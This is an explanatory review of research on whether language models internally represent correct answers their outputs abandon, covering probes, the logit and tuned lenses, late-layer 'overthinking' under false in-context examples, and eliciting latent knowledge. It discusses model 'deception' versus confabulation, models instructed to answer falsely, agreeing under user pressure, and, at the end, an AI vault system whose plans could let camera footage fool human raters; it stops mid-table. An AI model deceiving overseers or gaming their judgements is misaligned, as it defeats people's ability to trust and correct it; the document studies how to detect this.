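# Whether language models internally retain correct answers that their reasoning abandons

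## What it means for a model to know an answer it does not give

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its intermediate computations indicate the right one. In other cases, its written reasoning reaches the right answer but its reply gives a different one. Researchers call such cases "hidden knowledge" or "latent knowledge". They matter in practice because, if a model retains the right answer internally, people might be able to extract it when they cannot check the reply. Whether it is fair to say that the model "knew" the answer is harder to settle, and depends a good deal on how one measures knowing.

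In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers had also trained a small classifier, on other questions, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a proposed answer is correct. It scored "Volvo Buses" highest (0.465) and "Volvo" second (0.080), above every wrong answer, with "BMW" near the bottom at 0.024.

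### From tokens to hidden states

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so the list works as a running sum, the residual stream:

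$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum after the attention output is added. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The software then picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

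In this scheme, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A result that the model works out in a late layer can therefore reach the early layers only if the model writes it down and takes the written token as input. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, makes this possible. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and then use 340 as an input to the next step. A wrong step, once written, also becomes part of the input for every later token.

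Research on this subject often uses probes, the logit lens and forced answering. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from hidden states. The classifier that picked out Volvo Buses is a probe. The logit lens needs no training because it passes a middle layer's hidden state through the model's own output layer. Forced answering works on the text instead of hidden states. For example, a researcher might cut a forty-line solution after line ten, append "The answer is", and record which number the model writes.

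Other methods change the hidden states to see how the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another. For example, they might copy a hidden state from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is" and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". In steering, a researcher adds or removes a direction in the hidden states while the model generates text. They might add a direction that separates polite from rude writing and check whether the replies become more polite.

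Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a detector of wrong answers has an AUROC of 0.9, it will score a random wrong answer above a random right one nine times in ten. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still make poor yes-or-no decisions if its cut-off is too high or too low.

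### Knowledge as ranking

One reply to one question is a poor test of knowledge. The wording might have thrown the model off, or the token-by-token choice might have led it into an answer that it gives a lower overall probability than the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at all the plausible answers and ask how well some scoring method $S$ puts the right ones above the wrong ones. For a question $q$, with $\Omega$ the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$:

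$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

In words, $K$ is the share of pairs that the scoring method orders correctly.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, with three right answers ("Canberra", "the city of Canberra", "Canberra, ACT") and four wrong ones (Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Brisbane), which makes 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that the model's output probabilities rank the answers in this order: Sydney, "Canberra", Melbourne, "the city of Canberra", Perth, "Canberra, ACT", Brisbane. "Canberra" ranks above three wrong answers, "the city of Canberra" above two and "Canberra, ACT" above one, so 6 of the 12 pairs are ordered correctly and $K$ is 0.5. A probe on the hidden states might misplace only Sydney, ranking it above "Canberra, ACT" but below the other two right answers.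 It would then order 11 of the 12 pairs correctly, for a $K$ of 0.92. The model has hidden knowledge, in this sense, when an internal score yields a clearly higher $K$ than any score that uses only its output probabilities. For the Volvo question, with two right and four wrong answers, the output probabilities ordered 3 of 8 pairs correctly and the probe ordered all 8 correctly.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models of seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) answered each question once by always taking the most likely token and 1,000 more times by random sampling. Another language model graded the answers. On average, the dataset's correct answer was missing from the sample for 64% of questions, and the researchers added it by hand in those cases.

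The study compared an internal score, from a linear probe, with three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. In all twelve combinations of model and kind of fact, the probe beat the best external score, by 40% on average. The average gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap is small mainly because the True-or-False question worked well on it. When asked, Llama could confirm many of the answers it had failed to produce.

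In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the models never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been added to the samples.

The comparison is a little uneven because the probe was trained on labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores used no such training. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect the benefit of training. The never-sampled answers are harder to explain this way, because the probe's positive training examples were the model's own correct answers, so it had no opportunity to learn what a dataset's official answer looks like.

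In the B58 case, a better question, perhaps one that mentioned buses, might also have brought out the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without looking at hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in the Wikipedia passage it came from, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that when knowledge seems reachable only through a model's internals, its recall may actually depend on context.

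### Decodable, used, believed

"The model knew the answer" can mean that the answer was decodable, that the model used it, or that the model believed it. Each claim needs different evidence, and most experiments provide it for only one.

An answer is decodable if a probe or a lens can recover it from the hidden states. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the last layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time on trials where the model had picked a wrong one out of roughly fifty candidates, about 37 times the rate of guessing. A fair test uses questions outside the probe's training set and compares the probe with predictions made without access to the model's internals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for correct answers with simple features of the prompt and found that the hidden states added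 about three percentage points or less, which is within the noise. The paper describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". Even a successful probe may be detecting something related to truth rather than truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that errors based on a strong association produce hidden states much like those of correct recall.

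A probe may detect information that no later layer uses, a difficulty that Barez, Wu and colleagues discuss in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the "probe causality problem". Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations. Amnesic probing deletes the direction that the probe reads and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Patching that direction in from another run tests the effect of adding the information instead. If the behaviour changes as expected, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may have preserved the answer.

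Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe can read from a model overlaps with the information the model uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely about factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into thousands of simpler components, called features. They then ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two lists of 100 top features had only 12 in common. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Even the effective features did not control whether the model answered honestly. In one test of 800 statements,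 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true.

Belief asks for more again. Herrmann and Levinstein, who are philosophers, propose four conditions under which an internal representation deserves the name:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things that the model ought to get right.
- Coherence: it should give the same verdict on rephrasings of one claim, and opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation.
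- Uniformity: one way of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough by itself. An earlier set of probes scored over 80% on plain factual sentences but fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, since the property "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent as "this is true".

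One thought experiment illustrates how to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief. A model advises someone going out in the rain, who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief. The test is hard to run in general because a model that is trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but its output looks quite different.

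By this standard, the Volvo result shows only that the right answer was decodable. A probe's ranking does not show whether the model relied on the information, or whether the result would hold under negation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a looser approach, ascribing a belief to a system wherever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Even then, "belief" is an awkward word for language models, because a change of context shifts their apparent beliefs far more easily than a person's.

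### Disagreement without concealment

When a probe gets a question right and the model's output gets it wrong, it is tempting to say that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at how confident each side was and found that lying is seldom the best description. Their example is the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a model gave "yes" a high probability while a probe on its hidden states favoured "no". They sorted such disagreements into three classes:

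- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The probe wins here mostly because its confidence matches its accuracy better.
- Heterogeneity: the output does better on some questions and the probe on others, and the probe's share happens to be larger.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

Liu and colleagues keep the last of these in quotation marks. They consider such a pattern necessary for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another, but not enough to establish that it does.

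They tested two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true-or-false statements (CREAK). The figures for GPT-J, in percent correct, include an ensemble, which is a weighted average of the output's and the probe's predictions:

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

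Adding the output to the probe improved results on SciQ by almost two points, which should not happen if the probe simply detected what the output concealed. The output therefore carried information that the probe lacked. Only CREAK produced many cases of the "deception" pattern, and it also produced many in which the probe was wrong. The output did no better than chance on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt format per experiment, think a better prompt would probably have changed the results there. The models are now old and small, and the percentages are more dated than the classes.

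A model can score at chance simply because it gives the same answer to every question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like a striking case of a model knowing answers it does not give.

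But the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" already separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.89. The model scored "YES" above "NO" for all of them, but by a wider margin for valid ones. Changing the threshold for answering "YES", a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

Villuri and colleagues use this to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are useless. In the first, the model is miscalibrated: its output scores rank the cases well, but the threshold is wrong. In the second, the information is concealed. The probe succeeds but the output scores rank no better than chance, so only internal access would help. ("Concealed" describes where the information is and doesn't imply intention.) In the third, the probe fails too and can recover nothing. They found something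 close to this third situation on a task that asked where an ant ends up after a long series of moves on a grid, where the probe scored only 0.58.

A wrong threshold cannot directly account for the *Inside-Out* gap, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their order. But a wrong threshold can account for many simpler comparisons, in which a study counts how often the probe is right and the output wrong. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) made such a count for judgements of whether a candidate answer was valid. The probe was right and the output wrong in 32.0% of cases, and both were wrong in 18.0%. Overall, the probe was right 66% of the time and the output 50%. If the two were independent, those accuracies would produce 33% and 17%, so the count alone is not evidence that the output was suppressing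 what the probe could read.

### Between layers and between tokens

An override is a case in which a model represented or favoured the right answer at some point but gave a wrong one. The structure of a transformer allows this to happen in two places.

A model can lose a correct answer between layers while computing a single token. The answer builds up in the middle layers, and then something in the later layers or at the output displaces it. Villuri and colleagues tracked the first half of such a process in a small model, where the probe did little better than chance through layer 4 but reached an AUROC of about 0.95 by layer 16. None of this appears in the text, so only a probe, a lens or an intervention can detect it.

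A model can also abandon a correct answer as it writes out its reasoning. It writes a correct intermediate result, or would give the right answer if stopped at that point, but then continues to a different answer. A reader can sometimes see this in the text. Researchers can find where the answer changes by forcing the model to answer at successive points, and they can use probes to track its hidden states from token to token.

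A model comparing several candidates has to name them, so a probe that finds the right answer halfway through a chain of thought may have found a conclusion that the model later dropped, or only the next name it was about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved correctly. At the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe of the same type identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% for guessing.

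The pattern did not hold when Han and colleagues tested a larger model on exam questions in its reasoning mode. They found the final answer far easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues could not tell whether the model, the task or the probe explained the different result, because all three had changed between the two experiments. Forced answering avoids part of this problem because it records an answer instead of inferring one, but the interruption may also produce an answer that the model had not yet settled on.

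## False examples in the prompt: right in the middle layers, wrong at the output

A few solved examples in a prompt usually help a language model do a task better, but if the solutions are wrong, the model often copies the mistakes. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, suspected that a model copying mistakes still represents the right answer internally. They looked for the layer at which its answer changes, and found the first clear case of later layers overriding an answer from earlier ones.

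Halawi and colleagues tested eleven models, with between 0.4 and 20 billion parameters, on fourteen text classification datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive or negative, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and which topic a news article belongs to. Each prompt held up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item for the model to label. In one condition the labels were right. In another, the researchers consistently permuted them, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". With more than two classes, they rotated the labels, so all the vegetables might be labelled "sport", all the sports "animal" and all the animals "vegetable". They ran 1,000 prompts per model and dataset.

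GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with 40 permuted examples than with 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by only 15 points. On tasks with three or more labels, the permuted examples also made GPT-J about twice as likely to give the label that the permutation assigned, so it was following the pattern and not just making more random errors.

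### The logit lens

To find out what a model would have answered earlier in its processing, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the method to a blogger who applied it to GPT-2 in 2020 and found that the guesses from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the final one. For layer $\ell$, the lens computes

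$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token after layer $\ell$. LayerNorm, which the model itself applies just before its output layer, rescales the hidden state to a standard size, since the residual stream can grow a good deal as layers add to it. $W_U$ is the output matrix, or unembedding, with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled hidden state by a row, number by number, and adding the products gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the total. If one token's logit is 1.1 higher than another's, its probability is about three times as large.

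At the final layer, this is exactly the calculation that produces the model's output. At an earlier layer it leaves something out, because the real output also depends on what the later layers add:

$$\mathrm{logits}_{\mathrm{final}} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} \Delta_k\Big)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$. The lens sets the whole sum to zero, as if the remaining layers did nothing.

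Halawi and colleagues also corrected for any general preference for one label. On a task with two labels, they counted an answer as right when the correct label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. A model that outputs "True" for everything can therefore score well, as can the model from the previous section that always answered "YES". This makes the layers easier to compare, but the percentages do not measure how often a model would write the right word. Without the correction, some early layers did no better than guessing, although the main pattern held on most datasets.

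### Where the answers diverge

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The accuracies then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with permuted ones. They call the fall "overthinking", since stopping at an earlier layer would have given better accuracy. They found it in all eleven models, including three that had gone through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

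They then removed the entire late layers, meaning those after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, and measured accuracy again. They also tried removing only the attention heads in those layers, or only the MLPs. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the fourteen datasets.

| | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples, full model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
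| Correct examples, late layers removed | 53.7 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
| Permuted examples, full model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| Permuted examples, late layers removed | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| Permuted examples, only late attention removed | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Permuted examples, only late MLPs removed | 42.9 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Removing the late layers helped GPT-J by far the most, raising its accuracy on permuted prompts by ten points. Removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much, which suggests that the damage comes from late layers attending to the examples. Removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX, where each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

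The false examples had already lowered GPT-J's accuracy considerably by layer 16, where the model scored 64.0% with correct examples and 47.7% with permuted ones. That gap of 16 points grew to 28 by the output. Stopping early also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the late layers' errors have nothing to do with false labels. The effect depended on the prompt's wording. When Halawi and colleagues tried fifteen prompt formats for one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them.

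### How a false induction head copies a label

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's hidden state. Some heads, known as induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head gives B a large weight, which makes the model more likely to predict B next. The induction head can find B because a head in an earlier layer has recorded in B's hidden state that A came before it.

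Halawi and colleagues proposed that some late heads do the same with wrong labels, matching the kind of item instead of the exact word. Suppose a prompt contains "tomato: sport", "garlic: sport" and "hockey: animal" and ends with "beet:".

1. While the model processes the examples, each label's hidden state picks up information about the item before it. Both "sport" tokens now carry the information that they follow a vegetable.
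2. At the end of the prompt, earlier layers have worked out that a beet is a vegetable.
3. A late head matches the two and gives most of its weight to the labels that follow vegetables.
4. The head copies "sport" into the hidden state of the last token, which pushes the logit for "sport" above the one for "vegetable".

The first two steps are an inference from how ordinary induction heads work. For the third, Halawi and colleagues gave each head $h$ a score, where $x$ is the new item, $y_i$ the label of example $x_i$, $m$ the number of possible labels and $\mathrm{Att}^h$ the weight that the head gives a label:

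$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

With three possible labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its weight on labels that follow vegetables and a total of 0.1 on the others scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that puts 0.2 on the labels after each of the three classes scores zero. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer.

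They took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. On average over the fourteen datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples. A small part of that came from a 1.3-point drop in accuracy with correct examples. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. For the fourth step, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five.

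The evidence is fairly strong because Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only a toy task about animals, vegetables and sports, and the effect carried over to real datasets. But zeroing those heads left about 60% of the gap. Other components may contribute, or zeroing a head may itself do some damage, since a head's normal output can be far from zero. Copying also can't fully explain learning from examples. As *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out, a copying account predicts failure whenever the right label is missing from the examples.

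### The lens, the probe and the tuned lens

Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct answer from the lens is more informative than one from a probe, because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. A correct answer from the lens lies along a direction that the model's own output layer reads.

That is an advantage, but the output layer reads that direction only at the end, and a late layer may have erased the answer by then. As Barez and colleagues put it, the lens is correlational. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching these methods, notes that the lens can also miss information the model relies on later, because that information may never show up as a top-ranked token.

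Belrose and colleagues, who include Halawi and Steinhardt, raised a more basic objection. The lens is reliable only if middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer, and in many models they don't. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens is also biased towards some words. If the final layer gives a word an average probability of 5% over a long text, an unbiased lens should give it 5% on average too. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average lens distribution differed from the final one by four to five bits at most layers, whereas the same measure between Pythia models of 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of lens readings can't be treated as a belief changing in response to evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict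 which way the "belief" would move.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a translation step for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s way of representing words into the last layer's, and $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers usually add. Belrose and colleagues trained both to match the model's final probabilities on ordinary text. They did not use correct answers as targets, so training did not reward the tuned lens for working out answers that the model lacks. They also removed from the model's hidden states the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens closely tracked its influence on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

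Overthinking also appeared under the tuned lens in three models that the plain lens could not read. On a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, accuracy with false examples peaked at 40–45% in an early layer and then fell to the level of guessing, 33%. The pattern is therefore not limited to the plain lens, although even a 45% peak shows little knowledge to override.

More recent checks suggest that the plain lens is safer in middle and late layers than in early ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in the early layers the tuned lens shows mostly very common words, while the plain lens shows mostly rarer ones, and the paper describes those early readings as hard to trust. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the lens to judge whether a model already favoured the right answer, and the plain and tuned versions agreed at least 99.2% of the time.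 The lens agreed only about 75% of the time with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model put it into words. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the right answer and the lens did not.

### In-context fixation

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led *Cognitive Dissonance*) reports a much stronger version of the effect. The prompt contains eight examples that all have the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". In six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the dog descriptions was 12% or lower. With four "cat" and four "dog" examples, it was between 51% and 86%.

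In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, even when every example used "cat". By layer 14 the rate had dropped to 0%. Liu describes the model as encoding the right answer and then overriding it.

A middle layer could score 100% by favouring "dog" no matter what the prompt described, because every item in the test describes a dog and counts as right if "dog" gets a higher probability than "cat". With balanced examples, the lens started from the same 100% and ended at 49%, no better than chance. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels out any bias in the lens. That is true of the difference between them, but showing that the middle layers had identified the animal would also require lens readings for cat descriptions.

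To test for causation, Liu used activation patching, copying the outputs of a few attention layers for each item from a run with balanced examples into the run where every example had the answer "cat". In Pythia-1B, patching three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89% of the difference between the two runs.

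So attention in those layers transmits the effect of the one-sided examples. It is less clear whether it overrides a finished answer, because the patched activations come from a run with good examples and could carry the right answer. Three of the five Llama layers are 7, 9 and 10, so the examples were already having an effect while the lens still favoured "dog". Deleting heads also worked less well than in GPT-J. When Liu zeroed the heads in Pythia-1B that most favoured the wrong label, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, presumably because other heads had the same effect.

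Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Although this left no single wrong label to copy, the models put 42–67% of their probability on the five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu attributes this to models treating the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers. On that account, "dog" gets so little probability mainly because it is not on the list, which is a different failure from imitating a false claim. But the list can't be all that matters, because one correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, just before the question, and had no effect when placed first.

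### Letter counts that fade before the output

Late layers may also suppress right answers when the prompt contains nothing false. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked 2024 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters to complete sentences like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models were right about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers evenly.

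Linear probes did far better. At the last token of the word, they recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words they had not been trained on. They succeeded whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy was consistently below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B, the only model Datta and colleagues tested there, so some of the information had not reached that position.

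Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered items, tracking the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads widened this gap by about nine percentage points and its MLP by another eight. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP alone widened it by about 7.5 points. They conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it in favour of a simple habit such as always answering "1".

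The probe results support only part of this. A word's hidden state may contain information about its spelling, and a linear probe can add up the letters from that, so the model need not have counted them. The lens results are subject to a selection effect, because on items the model gets wrong, the wrong count must end up more probable than the right one. If early layers give every digit a tiny probability, as they often do, that gap has to open in some later layer, whether or not the right count was ever ahead. Patching revealed no heads that specialise in carrying the count and only traces of suppression. A model that never used its spelling information would explain the evidence at least as well as one that counted correctly and then changed its answer.

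*CoRect* (2026) comes closer to showing that right answers lead at an intermediate layer and are then overtaken. It examined errors on questions where text in the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In over 56% of these errors, the right answer appeared under the lens and then disappeared. It disappeared over the later layers in 154 of these cases and only at the last layer in 128. *CoRect* acknowledges that some of these changes may be legitimate steps in the model's reasoning.

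### A suppressed answer or an intermediate step

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a case in which the true answer is clearly a step toward the model's output. They gave models false sums like "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. Given 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the answer that fits the pattern 86% of the time. They traced which attention heads affect the output and concluded that the early layers first compute the ordinary sum, 6, and a group of late heads adds one. When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from a prompt containing ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition every time.

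This is better described as following an odd exercise than as suppressing a belief that 3+3 is 6, though it closely resembles overthinking. The true answer comes first, late heads change it under the influence of false examples, and disabling a few heads restores it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar pattern when it told a model not to use a particular word. In the runs where the model obeyed, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell, while in the runs where it failed, the probability kept rising. The late suppression in that case was part of following the instruction. Late layers also don't always reverse a right answer when something pushes the model towards a wrong one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested models under pressure from a user and found the rise and fall in two smaller models but not in Llama-3.1-70B.

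A prompt with permuted labels could also be an odd exercise in which the permuted labels are the right answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored flipped labels as correct and found that all its models could learn them from examples. To test whether their models had merely learned new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and again gave the models wrong examples. If the models had been ignoring what the labels mean, the middle layers should have looked the same in both versions, but stopping early gave better than chance accuracy only with the real words. This rules out the simplest kind of relabelling, though a model could still arrive at the ordinary label first and then swap it, as Gemma did with the sums.

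The size of the recovery also limits how often "knew and overrode" can apply. With permuted examples, GPT-J was wrong on 62.6% of items at the output and 52.3% at layer 16, a difference of about a sixth of its final errors. The true share of overridden answers could be larger if the late layers also corrected some wrong answers, which would offset some of the overrides, but the averages give no direct evidence of that.

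The claim that the model knew the right answer is easier to defend than the claim that it overrode that answer. To consistently label vegetables "sport" and sports "animal", a model has to tell vegetables from sports. Where GPT-J followed the permutation reliably, it was probably using the right classification to find the wrong label, and forty consistent examples were good evidence that the prompt called for the wrong label.

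## Models trained to answer falsely: recovering the truth with probes

False examples in a prompt influence a model only while it is working on that prompt. Training changes the model's weights, so it can make the model keep giving false answers across prompts. This can happen unintentionally, because people who reward answers that look right to them also reward wrong answers they can't tell from right ones. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. Researchers now call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

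### The vault and the reporter

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for a person to operate. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model would rate highly.

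This search could select a plan that lets a thief take the diamond, as long as the thief leaves a convincing fake or tampers with the camera so that the footage looks perfect. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless it had computed internally that the thief would leave a fake. If people had access to that information, they would reject the plan.

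Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on questions about situations that people fully understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

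At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for instance, the direct translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond still in the room?" differ in only one of these cases:

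| | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door holds and the thief leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly carries off the diamond | No | No | No |
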